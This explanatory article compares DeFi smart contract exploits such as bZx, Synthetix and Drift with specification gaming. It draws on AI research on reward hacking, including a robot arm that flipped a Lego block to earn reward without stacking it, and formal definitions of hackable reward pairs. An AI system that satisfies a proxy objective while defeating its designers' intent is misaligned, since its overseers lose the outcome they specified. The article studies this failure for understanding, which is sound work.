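# Smart contract exploits as a real-world record of specification gaming

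## What is a smart contract, and what does it mean to game its rules?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically according to its written rules. People use these programs to trade, lend, borrow and vote on shared funds without a bank or broker, and the resulting services are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. *SoK* (2021), a survey of the field that Werner, Perez and colleagues kept updating, reports that DeFi deposits grew from about 700 million dollars at the start of 2020 to more than 150 billion in April 2022. Deposits were 83.95 billion dollars on 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026).

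Since 2016, people have repeatedly collected money from smart contracts in ways that the rules allowed but the designers never intended. AI researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, and their best-known examples come from simulated robots and video games. Smart contracts provide a second set of examples, in which real money is at stake and anyone can inspect both the rules and the transactions.

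### How a blockchain runs a program

A blockchain is a public database that many computers keep identical copies of. The most important one here is Ethereum, which held about half of all deposits in decentralized finance (DeFi) in April 2022. Its users have accounts and change the database by sending transactions, which are signed requests to move ether, the blockchain's own currency, or to run a program. Transactions take effect in batches called blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous block, so nobody can alter an old entry without altering every later block. According to *Technical intro to Ethereum*, part of the Ethereum project's documentation, that would require the consensus of the entire network.

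On Ethereum, validators choose which transactions go into the next block. Each validator locks up 32 ether as a deposit against bad behaviour. According to *Blocks* in the same documentation, the network picks one validator at random every twelve seconds to bundle transactions together, run them in order and pass the result to the others. The other validators run the same transactions again and accept the block only if their results agree. Order matters because each transaction starts from whatever the previous one left behind. If Bob has half an ether and wants to spend 1.2, his payment goes through only if Alice's transfer of one ether to him comes before it.

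Validators check signatures, balances and whether the program ran as written, but not whether the program's author would have wanted the payment.

A single transaction can also run a long series of steps across several programs. It is atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or none do. If it fails, balances return to what they were, except that the sender still pays the network's fee.

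### Why the code pays without asking

A smart contract has its own address and balance, like a user's account, but no user controls it. It runs when somebody sends it a transaction. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared such a contract to a vending machine because the right inputs guarantee a certain output. The Ethereum developers' guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, illustrates the comparison with a contract that starts with 100 cupcakes and sells any number of them, while stocks last, to anyone who pays at least one ether for each. The code sets no other conditions on a purchase. If the owner had meant the cupcakes for a children's party, one per guest, a single guest could still buy all 100 and meet every condition in the code.

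The Ethereum project presents this automatic quality as the main benefit. On a separate page, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, it tells newcomers that nobody has to wait for a person to interpret or negotiate the terms. Two judges may interpret the same paper contract differently, whereas the same code gives the same result in the same circumstances. This benefits anyone with reason to distrust the other party or the court. But a judge who can misread a clause can also notice when a claimant is using it for something its drafters never intended. Without a judge, the drafters have to express their whole purpose in the code.

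Payments are hard to take back, too. On Uniswap, an exchange protocol (a protocol is a set of smart contracts that offer one service), no party can pause the core contracts or reverse a trade. Other protocols let a small committee or a vote change their settings, which leaves more room for correction. If enough of a blockchain's participants agree, they can also adopt a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that can rewrite past outcomes. Ethereum's participants did this in 2016 after an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund. Still, some people in DeFi regard whatever the code permits as legitimate. In *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei call "code is law" the field's unofficial ethos.

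The designer's job is harder still because anyone may deploy a contract, and contracts may call one another. This lets people combine services, which Werner and colleagues describe with the common comparison to Lego bricks. They add that the space of possible interactions is vast. Strangers can combine a lending service with programs that did not exist when its designer wrote the rules.

### A pool that sets its own price

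These contracts mostly handle tokens, which are assets that exist as entries in a smart contract's records. Some tokens are designed to stay worth one US dollar, and the "dollars" in the examples below are tokens of this kind.

On a stock exchange, prices come from people posting offers, and a trade happens where two offers meet. A trading pool has no offers. Depositors fill a smart contract with reserves of two tokens, in return for a share of the trading fees, and everybody else trades against those reserves at a price that the contract works out by formula. The design goes by the name of automated market maker. In its most common version the formula is

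x · y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool and k is a number that a trade has to leave unchanged. Whatever a trader puts in on one side, the formula fixes how much comes out on the other.

Suppose a pool holds x = 200,000 dollars and y = 100 coins, so k is 20 million. The quoted price of a coin is the ratio of the reserves, x/y, or 2,000 dollars. That is the price per coin for a vanishingly small purchase.

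Now somebody buys 20 coins. The pool has 80 left, so to keep the product at 20 million, its dollars must rise to 20,000,000 ÷ 80 = 250,000. The buyer therefore pays 50,000 dollars, an average of 2,500 a coin. The pool's quoted price is now 250,000 ÷ 80 = 3,125 dollars. One purchase has raised it by 56 per cent, although there has been no news about the coin and nobody else has changed their mind about what it is worth.

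The jump is bigger than the size of the purchase might suggest, because both reserves move: dollars go up while coins go down. Since y = k/x, the price x/y equals x²/k, so it grows with the square of the dollars in the pool. A quarter more dollars multiplies the price by 1.25², which is 1.5625. Maymin (2026), in *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens*, works through a smaller trade in which a deposit of a tenth of the reserve moves the price by 21 per cent, and that is simply 1.1². Depth dampens the effect. If the pool held 1,000 coins and 2 million dollars, the same 20 coins would cost about 40,800 dollars and leave the quoted price near 2,082. (Real pools also keep a fee from each trade. The formal definition in *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) allows for it by counting only part of the incoming tokens towards the product, which changes the numbers slightly and the logic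 not at all.)

People trust such a price mostly because of arbitrage, the practice of buying an asset in one market and selling it in another to profit from the difference. If a pool quotes 3,125 dollars for a coin that sells for 2,000 in other markets, traders will buy the coin elsewhere and sell it into the pool until the gap closes. Werner and colleagues describe these traders as critical to DeFi because they keep pool prices in line with the open market. The quoted price is therefore ordinarily a serviceable proxy for what the coin is worth. A proxy is the measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of what its designers care about.

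Trading in a pool changes its prices. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* warned as early as 2020 that a trader with large means relative to a pool can easily control its prices, so the pool "may not serve as a reliable price oracle". An oracle is the component that supplies a smart contract with a fact from outside it, usually a price.

### Loans and votes

A lending market is a protocol that pools savers' deposits and lends them out. It cannot examine a borrower's income or sue for an unpaid debt, so it relies on collateral. For an ordinary loan, the borrower hands over assets worth more than the loan. *Health Factor*, a help page from the large lending protocol Aave, gives the arithmetic. The protocol multiplies the value of the collateral by a figure called the liquidation threshold and divides by the debt. With $10,000 of ether as collateral, a threshold of 80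 per cent and a debt of $6,000, the result is 8,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 1.33.

The loan is safe from forced closure as long as the ratio is above 1. If ether lost a quarter of its value, the collateral would be worth 7,500 dollars and the ratio would be exactly 1. Any further fall would put the loan at risk of liquidation, in which outsiders buy the collateral at a discount and close the debt.

All this is meant to ensure that savers get their money back. The rule itself multiplies the amount of collateral by a reported price. A smart contract cannot look up anything outside the blockchain by itself, so for most assets the price has to come from an oracle. The rule serves its purpose as long as somebody could sell the collateral at close to that price.

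Aave sets the threshold by vote, and voting is the third building block. Werner and colleagues describe the usual path. A protocol starts out under its founders or a small council, who promise to give up control later. They do so by issuing a governance token, a tradable token whose holders vote on the protocol's rules and treasury. Together the holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose decisions smart contracts carry out. Anyone who holds enough tokens, or has been delegated enough by other holders, can make a proposal, which is written as executable code. It needs a minimum number of votes, the quorum, before it can take effect. DAO members therefore vote on the code that will run, whereas a company's shareholders pass a resolution that officers then act on.

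The vote counts tokens. Its designers presumably hope that it also reflects the judgement of people who will live with the result. That hope has some basis, since protocols often give tokens to their depositors and users, and the tokens often carry a claim on earnings. But the count does not depend on who holds the tokens or why.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Price, collateral value and vote count are all stand-ins, and AI researchers have spent years studying what happens when a capable agent pursues a stand-in. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI laboratory DeepMind define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for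 the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the red block would have raised its bottom face, but the agent earned the reward without stacking by flipping the block upside down.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, since the learning algorithm had done its job. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Conditions like these are easy to leave out, and often the designer never thought of the assumptions behind them. For example, designers tend to assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification. A DeFi contract that relies on a price its own users can move is open to much the same failure.

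A surprising solution can also be a good one. The same authors cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and was pivotal in the game. They place it on a spectrum with the flipped block and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. The same difficulty arises in DeFi. The designers of a trading pool rely on self-interested traders to correct its price, so an unexpected profit doesn't prove that anyone gamed the rules.

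Reward hacking is specification gaming in which an AI system earns a high reward without doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. It usually arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written π, is its way of choosing actions. The return of a policy, J(π), is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

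Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, the proxy that the agent optimises and the true reward that expresses what people want. Write J₁ for the return under the proxy and J₂ for the return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that

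J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. It is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the second result twice as highly. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that scores all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores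 the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone. An incomplete rule can therefore be harmless, depending on how much the missing parts matter relative to the parts it includes.

Skalse and colleagues define hackability by what could happen, and make no assumption about which policies an agent will try, because the behaviour of present-day learning methods is hard to predict. This makes unhackability a very strict standard. When every randomised policy is available, a proxy meets it only if it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts with a reference policy, which one can think of as normal behaviour, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs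 if the policy that does best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is probably closer to what people mean by an exploit. A pool's price tracks the market while traders behave as usual, but stops tracking it when somebody pushes the price as far as it will go.

A smart contract's rule corresponds to the reward function, the payout to the reward, the designers' purpose to the true objective, and a user's strategy to the policy. In the lending market, J₁ would be how much a user can take out under the rules, and J₂ would be how well the savers' money is secured. An ordinary borrower gets a loan and leaves good collateral behind, so the savers' money stays secure. A user games the contract by finding a strategy that raises J₁ and lowers J₂ while satisfying every condition in the code.

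The comparison with AI is inexact in places. AI developers choose a reward function to train an agent, but people who come across a smart contract already have their own aims and often know what its designers wanted. No one deploys J₂, the intended purpose, alongside the contract, so an observer has to infer it from the documentation, the designers' statements and what the service evidently does. Designers who have just lost money may also recall their intentions in a way that favors them.

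The formal definition is also too broad. It includes the theft of the secret keys that control a protocol's funds, because the thief gains, the depositors lose, and the code runs exactly as written. One could even argue that a key is a proxy for its owner's identity. If every theft counts as specification gaming, the comparison with AI becomes meaningless, so it needs some way to separate payouts that the rules allowed from break-ins that merely used the contract to move the funds.

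## Which exploits followed the rules, and which were ordinary break-ins?

Errors can enter a smart contract when designers turn their purpose into a specification and when programmers turn that specification into code. For example, designers who want savers to get their money back might specify that a borrower may owe at most 80 per cent of the reported value of the collateral. If the specification doesn't serve the purpose, even flawless code will carry out an unsafe rule, and whoever profits is gaming the specification in the same sense as the robot arm that flipped its block. If the code doesn't match the specification, the attacker is exploiting a programming mistake. A thief with a stolen key needs neither kind of error and can steal from a contract whose specification and code are both correct.

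Two tests are enough to classify most incidents. If the attacker needed a stolen key or forged approval to collect the money, it was a break-in. If the attacker needed neither, and the attack would still have worked had the programmers made no mistakes, the rule was at fault.

The survey by Werner and colleagues gives the second question a more exact form. A protocol has intended properties, each of which holds or fails at any moment, such as "every loan has enough collateral". Write P for such a property and G for the facts outside the blockchain that it depends on. The contract never sees G, only an estimate of it, Ĝ. An attacker who pushes the estimate away from the truth can create a situation where

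P(Ĝ) ≠ P(G),

so that a loan passes the test at the reported price and would fail it at the true one. The gap can also open by accident. In November 2020 Dai, a token meant to stay at one dollar, traded at 1.30 dollars on the exchange Coinbase for about twenty minutes. The lending protocol Compound relied partly on Coinbase's price, and the jump triggered liquidations of about 89 million dollars of collateral.

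This definition depends heavily on intention. A pool price that has drifted from the market price violates no intended property of the pool, but it becomes a weakness once a lending contract uses it as the market price.

The survey's main distinction, between technical and economic security, is separate from the one between following the rules and breaking in. An exploit is technical if the attacker can carry it out atomically, so that it either makes money or fails and costs a fee. It is economic if other people have time to react, so the attacker can lose money. Distorting a pool's price for a single transaction is therefore technical, and distorting its average price over a longer period is economic, although the lending rule at fault may be nearly the same. Exploits of programming errors also count as technical. Of the 28 technical exploits from 2020 and 2021 that Werner and colleagues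 list, 17 used programming errors, ten relied on a distorted pool price and one was a governance attack. The distinction helps show how much risk an attacker runs, but not whether the rule or the programming failed.

### Stolen control

The two largest thefts of the second quarter of 2026 were break-ins, but each had a stage that looks like gaming. On 1 April attackers took about 285 million dollars from Drift, a trading protocol on the Solana blockchain. *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026), from the blockchain security company Hacken, describes how the attackers spent about six months deceiving the council that controlled the protocol, until they held transactions its members had signed in advance. Solana lets a holder submit such transactions later without asking the signers again. The attackers then issued a fake governance token, used it to inflate an oracle price, and drained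 the vaults in roughly twelve minutes. Drift's council had no timelock, a required delay between approving a change and putting it into effect, so the team had no time to stop them.

Reports that Drift involved a falsely priced token were therefore correct. But according to Hacken, the attack depended on the signed approvals, and a stranger who issued the same token without them would presumably have failed. Drift fails the first question and counts as a break-in.

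KelpDAO lost about 292 million dollars on 18 April. It issues a token called rsETH, which is supposed to be backed by ether, and it used a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Before the bridge released tokens on one side, a verifier had to confirm that the transfer was genuine. KelpDAO relied on a single verifier. The attackers corrupted the data service that the verifier depended on and obtained about 116,500 unbacked rsETH. They used these as collateral to borrow ether on Aave, leaving roughly 177 million dollars of bad debt.

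The Aave stage is awkward to classify. Aave's contracts applied their usual collateral rule and paid out against tokens that turned out to be counterfeit. Taken alone, Aave looks like a sound program carrying out an unsafe rule. But the counterfeits existed only because someone had tampered with a verifier's data, and no ordinary user could have created them by following the bridge's rules. Kelp's designers could be faulted for accepting one verifier's confirmation in place of a real deposit, but calling that confirmation a gamed "proxy" stretches the term so far that it would also cover getting through a border check with a forged passport.

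### Errors in the arithmetic

Programming mistakes are harder to classify. Werner and colleagues explain that Ethereum's programs can only calculate with whole numbers, so each protocol counts in a tiny unit, often a billionth of a billionth of a token. Divisions rarely come out even, so the code has to round. Suppose a pool's formula prices a tiny purchase at 1.9 units, but the code rounds down and charges 1. The pool loses far less than a cent, but the buyer gets a 47 per cent discount. If traders can repeat the purchase cheaply, or a later calculation magnifies the error, the losses can become substantial.

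Balancer, an exchange protocol built on trading pools, suffered a large theft through a flaw of this family in November 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, files it under "Rounding Precision Loss" in its review of the year. (One smaller blockchain, Gnosis Chain, later adopted a hard fork over it.)

The Balancer exploit could be counted as gaming, because the attacker stole no key and the contracts did what their code said. People who hold that code is law would say the code was the only specification anyone had agreed to. AI researchers also apply the term fairly loosely. The collection that Krakovna and colleagues assembled, for example, includes agents that exploited bugs in their simulators. But nobody at Balancer had chosen a rule that gave money away through rounding. Better arithmetic would have closed the gap without anyone having to rethink what the pool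 should measure, whereas a lending contract that relies on a price an attacker can move would still be unsafe even if its code were rewritten perfectly. That seems a good enough reason to count arithmetic errors separately, though someone with a different idea of "the rules" would include them.

When the rule itself fails, the security industry calls the flaw a business logic vulnerability. OWASP's *SC02:2026 Business Logic Vulnerabilities* (2026), part of a catalogue of smart contract weaknesses, describes flaws that remain when the low-level checks are correct. The code runs as written, but the rules it implements are unsafe. Mango Markets, where a trader drove up the price of his own collateral and borrowed against it, is a clear example.

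OWASP's own examples are harder to classify. Its sample of a flawed lending contract sets the borrowing limit at 75 per cent of the loan requested and ignores the collateral, which no designer would specify. As printed, the contract would refuse every loan, so the sample has a bug of its own. In one of OWASP's two case studies from 2025, the lending protocol Abracadabra lost 12.9 million dollars because its contracts kept counting collateral after closing the position it belonged to. In the other, a calculation inside a Yearn pool failed under extreme inputs, and attackers created unbacked claims on the pool, which cost it about 9 million dollars. Both look more like programming mistakes than unsafe rules, though one could call the missing safeguard a design fault. Specifications seldom cover every case, and when one is left out, it can be impossible to say whether the specification or the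 code was wrong.

Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. *DeFiScreener* (2026), which analyses 573 attacks, includes access control failures under "business logic", whereas OWASP's use of the term assumes that access controls are working. Counts of "business logic" incidents from the two schemes therefore can't be compared.

### What the incident counts include

The most detailed academic count comes from Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*. They used three public lists of hacks to collect 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least 3.24 billion dollars. They labelled each incident by hand, and at least two of them reviewed every entry. They counted any series of actions that caused an unexpected financial loss as an incident, so the 181 include accidents and scams by a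 protocol's own operators.

Their labels roughly match the division into code, rules and control. Mistakes in the contract code contributed to 42 per cent of incidents, flaws in the protocol's design to 40 per cent, and outside services such as key management and operators to 30 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one incident can have several causes. The most common type in the design group was manipulation of a price oracle on the blockchain, with 28 incidents, or 15 per cent of all incidents. The design group also included three governance attacks, and the third group included 22 incidents involving stolen keys and wallets.

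The design group is too broad to use as a count of gaming, because it also includes tokens that did not follow the expected technical standard and hostile programs disguised as ordinary tokens. Price and governance attacks alone account for at most 31 of the 181, or 17 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also found that 103 attacks, which they give as 56 per cent, left time for a rescue. They measured the time between an attacker placing a program on the blockchain and that program first doing harm. During that interval anyone could have read the program and perhaps acted first, even if the theft itself took place in a single transaction. The interval averaged about an hour for attacks on protocol design. Defenders seldom used it, and only one protocol in the dataset paused its contracts within an hour of the start of an incident.

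More recent counts from commercial trackers disagree. For the second quarter of 2026, DefiLlama (2026), a site that collects data on DeFi, counted 99 hacks, more than in any earlier quarter. Hacken counted 67 incidents, with losses of about 764 million dollars. Contract bugs accounted for 44 of the 67 incidents but only about 11 per cent of the losses, while 21 failures of keys, signers and infrastructure accounted for 88 per cent. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports a third tally of 222 incidents for the same three months.

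The dollar totals are much closer than the counts. EconoTimes gives the third tally's losses for the following quarter as 1.28 billion dollars, up 56.2 per cent, which implies about 820 million for the second quarter. So that tally has more than three times as many incidents as Hacken's but only about 7 per cent more in losses. Most of the difference in counts must be small thefts that one tracker lists and another leaves out.

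The scope of a loss tally can affect its total more than its thoroughness does. For the first quarter of 2026, Hacken reported losses of 482.6 million dollars, while The Defiant's *Q2 2026 Sets All-Time High for DeFi Hack Count With ~70 Exploits* (2026) cites DefiLlama data showing about 169 million. BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026) says Hacken's figure included 282 million from a single scam against the owner of a hardware wallet. That scam would not belong in a list of attacks on DeFi protocols, and without it the two totals are about 30 million apart.

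Trackers also differ over causes. DefiLlama attributed 45 per cent of second-quarter losses to compromised keys or access, while Hacken attributed 88 per cent to operational failures. KelpDAO probably explains most of the gap, because Hacken treats it as an operational failure and DefiLlama calls it a bridge exploit. Moving the KelpDAO loss out of Hacken's operational group would lower that group's share to 50 per cent.

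The lists also grow over time. DefiLlama listed about 70 hacks for the second quarter in mid-June and 99 by early July. That is more than two weeks at the earlier pace would add, so late additions probably contributed. For the third quarter, EconoTimes has so far reported two tallies, one of 268 incidents and $1.28 billion and another of 107 incidents and $1.18 billion.

### How much of the record is gaming?

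*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) is the best source for answering this question because it breaks down both incidents and losses by root cause. It covers 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026, with losses of $7.76 billion. The totals below add up its categories under increasingly broad definitions of gaming.

| What counts as gaming | Incidents | Share of incidents | Losses | Share of losses |
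|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation, flash-loan and governance attacks | 53 | 24% | $1.14bn | 15% |
| The same, plus logic errors | 90 | 41% | $1.44bn | 18% |
| The same, plus arithmetic errors and reentrancy | 111 | 51% | $1.98bn | 26% |
| The same, plus access-control failures | 141 | 65% | $2.97bn | 38% |

Reentrancy is a programming mistake in which a contract pays out before updating its records, so the recipient can claim the same balance again. The last row is the most doubtful. If a contract doesn't check who is calling it, its code allows any stranger to take the money. But *Root Cause of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks* (2025), a review of research and incidents, points out that access-control cases involve human failings as well as missing checks, and some are probably closer to cases of stolen keys.

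Even the first row includes an ambiguous case. The lending protocol Euler accounts for 197 million of the 266 million dollars under flash loans, and its loss could be blamed on either the rule or a missing check. Leaving Euler out lowers the narrow share of losses from 15 to 12 per cent. Beyer also files governance attacks under "human-vector" causes, together with phishing and stolen keys. His headline figure, that such causes made up about half of all losses, therefore doesn't measure break-ins alone, because it includes Beanstalk, the best-known vote takeover.

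A different method gives a similar share. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted incidents in which a contract completed an operation that relied on a value that was no longer sound, such as a price, an exchange rate or a pool's recorded reserves. The outcome also had to differ materially from what a sound value would have produced. Of 754 catalogued incidents, 177 met these criteria, or 23 per cent. This group excludes ordinary access-control bugs and reentrancy but includes some accounting mistakes, such as a formula that uses the wrong units, so it is somewhat wider than the narrow definition.

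Under that narrow definition, between a sixth and a quarter of recorded incidents are specification gaming. Counting every programming mistake that a stranger could exploit raises the share to half or more, so the choice of definition affects the share more than the choice of dataset does.

Shares of losses are much less stable than shares of incidents. The eight largest incidents in Beyer's data account for half of all losses, so the classification of a single theft can change the shares greatly. In Hacken's figures for the second quarter of 2026, manipulation of prices and pool reserves accounts for nine of 67 incidents and 0.3 per cent of losses. If the Drift theft were reclassified as price manipulation because of its fake token, the share of losses would rise to 38 per cent.

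All these counts leave out most of the gaming that profits from the order of transactions. Zhou and colleagues included such profits only where their three lists of hacks had recorded them, and counted two cases of front-running, in which someone gets a transaction in ahead of another person's to profit from it. Lists of hacks record events that somebody reported as a loss. A trader who gets a slightly worse price because a stranger's transaction went first may never notice, and is unlikely to report it.

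## What changed when anyone could borrow millions for a single transaction?

Distorting a pool's price takes enough money to move it, and until 2020 a trader usually had to own that money. Flash loans removed this requirement by lending without collateral, on the condition that the borrower repays within the same transaction. The investor Haseeb Qureshi, in *Flash Loans* (2020), credits the idea to Max Wolff, whose protocol Marble introduced it in 2018. Aave began advertising flash loans widely in January 2020, and about six weeks later somebody used one to take roughly $350,000 from the lending protocol bZx.

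### Why the lender gets its money back

The lender in a flash loan is a smart contract that holds a pool of deposits. It pays out the money, the borrower's program runs, and the contract then checks that the pool has its money back. If the check fails, the whole transaction fails, and because transactions are atomic, everything the borrower did with the money is undone too. Suppose somebody borrows a million dollars, buys coins and can sell them for only $990,000. She can't repay, so the loan, the purchase and the sale are all undone. The pool still has its million, and she has lost only the network's fee.

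The finance professor Jayanth Varma points out in *bZx attack translated into mainstream finance* that a bank can't finance a factory, wait to see whether it makes a profit, and then undo both the loan and the building if it doesn't. Banks therefore have to care who the borrower is. A flash lender doesn't, and can let a stranger borrow the entire pool. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) notes that the main risk left to the lender is a bug in the contracts.

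The loans are also very cheap. Interest normally compensates a lender for the risk of default and for what the money could have earned elsewhere, but a flash loan begins and ends before anyone else could have used it. Qureshi expected competition to push the price towards zero. The trading protocol dYdX already charged practically nothing in early 2020. Aave charged 0.09 per cent, or $900 on a million dollars. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) puts the fee in Aave's third version at 0.05 per cent.

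Most people who take out flash loans have ordinary reasons. In July 2020, one borrowed about $2.05 million, exchanged one dollar-pegged token for another in one pool, exchanged it back at a slightly better rate in a second pool, and kept $16,182. This is arbitrage, but the loan opens it to someone without two million dollars. Flash loans can also be used for refinancing. Someone who owes $40 against $100 of ether and finds a cheaper lender can take a $40 flash loan, pay off the old debt, move the freed ether to the new lender, borrow $40 there, and repay the flash loan.

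Qureshi doubted that people would keep using flash loans for arbitrage, since professional traders had their own money and early borrowers often paid Aave more in fees than they earned. But usage grew quickly. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans on Aave between January and September 2020, mostly for arbitrage and liquidations, and Saggers and colleagues found about 60,000 by 2023. But four of the five largest loans that Saggers and colleagues found were used to fund attacks.

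### Two losses in four days

bZx offered loans and margin trading, in which a customer borrows to enlarge a bet. On 15 February 2020 a trader used part of a flash loan to place a bet so large that bZx had to buy far more of a bitcoin-backed token than the Uniswap pool it used could comfortably supply. The purchase drove the price to about three times the market level, and the trader then sold the same token into the pool at the inflated price. bZx was left with a position worth much less than the debt behind it.

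The trader made about 1,194 ether, which Qin and colleagues value at $350,000. bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ether, nearly twice as much. Most of the difference remained in the pool as a distorted price, and other traders could profit by correcting it. The network fee for the main transaction was $8.21, according to The Defiant's *Arbs Exploit DeFi to Make $900k in Seconds*. (Qin and colleagues give $132, but they include 74 smaller transactions that the trader used over the next two days to collect the gain.)

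On 18 February somebody exploited bZx again, this time through its rule for valuing collateral, which relied on current exchange prices that a large purchase could move. The trader drove the price of a token meant to be worth one dollar up to about $2.50, pledged the token as collateral, borrowed more ether than it was really worth, and never repaid that loan. The trader gained about 2,381 ether, or $635,000, and paid a network fee of a little over $100. The lenders lost about 2,700 ether. The trader's flash loan came from bZx itself, which had started offering them only days before.

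Only the second incident is clearly specification gaming, though press reports treated the two as a pair. In the first, a programming mistake kept a safeguard in bZx's code from rejecting a position worth less than its debt. OpenZeppelin (2020) attributed the second less to a coding error than to reliance on "dubious price sources". The security researcher samczsun had described this kind of weakness in bZx in 2019, in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*. The company added a check and thought it had solved the problem, its co-founder Kyle Kistner told CoinDesk for *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About the DeFi Flash Loan Attack*. It had also paid for an independent audit.

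Both traders took much less than the rules allowed. Qin and colleagues recreated the state of the blockchain just before each incident and calculated what the same strategy could have earned. The first trader could have made $829,500, or 2.37 times as much, and the second $1.1 million, or 1.73 times as much. The second factor may be conservative. The model's best result was 6,324 ether, about 2.7 times the actual gain, but that transaction would have been too long for a block in February 2020. The published factor seems to come from a shorter version that the researchers tested, which made 4,167 ether.

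According to a summary of the study on the blog Hacking Distributed (2020), extra capital would not have raised the traders' return, because the pools they traded through were too small. Once flash loans were available, the size of the pools limited how much a trader could steal, and the trader's own wealth no longer mattered.

### The same kind of trade with real savings

In December 2019, two months before the bZx attacks, a trader used his own money to manipulate a price that the Synthetix protocol relied on. Synthetix issues tokens that track the prices of other assets, and holders of its main token back the payouts. One of the tracking tokens followed MKR, the governance token of the lending protocol MakerDAO. Few people traded MKR, and Synthetix took its price partly from a Uniswap pool. The trader repeatedly moved the price in that pool while holding tokens that would gain from the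 move.

This took about $340,000, according to *DeFi’s Double-Edged Sword*, an article by the smart contract auditor Quantstamp. The Block's *A post-mortem* (2020) reports a confirmed gain of about $26,000, less than 8 per cent of the money committed. The second bZx trader made more than 5,000 times the network fee.

Synthetix's wider losses were harder to attribute. The Block traced about $1.47 million to eleven addresses but could confirm manipulation by only one of them. Synthetix's founder, Kain Warwick, thought most of the others were independent traders who had noticed the pattern and joined in. The blogger who publicised the affair admitted to doing this.

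The Synthetix trader also worked in the open for long enough that others began trading against him, which added money to the pool and made its price harder to move. After about a day of discussion, Synthetix shut the market. Synthetix's *SIP-34* (2019), the proposal to do so, explains that the system could not safely be a larger market than the one that supplied its price. Nobody could react partway through the second bZx trade, because all its steps ran in a single transaction. That advantage comes from atomic transactions, though, and a rich trader could have had it without borrowing.

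### Are flash loans the cause?

Many people blamed the loans. Tom Bean, bZx's chief executive, disagreed, though he had an obvious interest in doing so. In a message quoted by cryptonewz (2020), he called the flash loan "just a tool" that had worked correctly and that the trader could have obtained elsewhere. Observers with less at stake mostly agree with him. Qin and colleagues write that flash loans are "merely a mechanism that accelerates these attacks", and Quantstamp says they introduce no new vulnerabilities. The Synthetix case is good evidence for this view, since the trader there exploited much the same weakness without a flash loan.

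Qureshi calls the argument "both correct and incredibly incorrect". A rich trader could always have carried out these attacks, but few people have both millions of dollars and the knowledge to attack a smart contract. Flash loans removed the need to have the money. Attackers also no longer had to use their own funds, which an exchange might trace or refuse. Quantstamp, despite its position on vulnerabilities, also notes that the attacker only has to hide the proceeds.

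The most quoted early count seems to support Qureshi, but with caveats. Oosthoek (2021), in *Flash Crash for Cash*, collected 20 incidents from May 2019 to November 2020. Ten involved combinations of several protocols, and Oosthoek describes nine of those ten as price attacks funded by flash loans. But three of the nine were weaknesses that researchers reported before anyone stole anything, so no loan funded them. The other six cost about $30.5 million, or three-quarters of all losses in the sample, and more than two-thirds of that came from a single theft at Harvest, an investment protocol. One of the six is the first bZx incident, which Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* says was not an oracle attack.

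Later counts differ on how common flash loans are in attacks. *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (2023) puts them in around half of DeFi attacks, whereas Saggers and colleagues found them in 45 of roughly 150. Neither figure shows how many attacks would have happened without the loans, and both combine specification gaming with the exploitation of programming errors. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists thefts from Grim Finance and Popsicle Finance in which borrowed money made a reentrancy error and a double-claiming error, respectively, more profitable to exploit. The term "flash-loan attack" therefore identifies how an attack was funded but not what was wrong with the contract.

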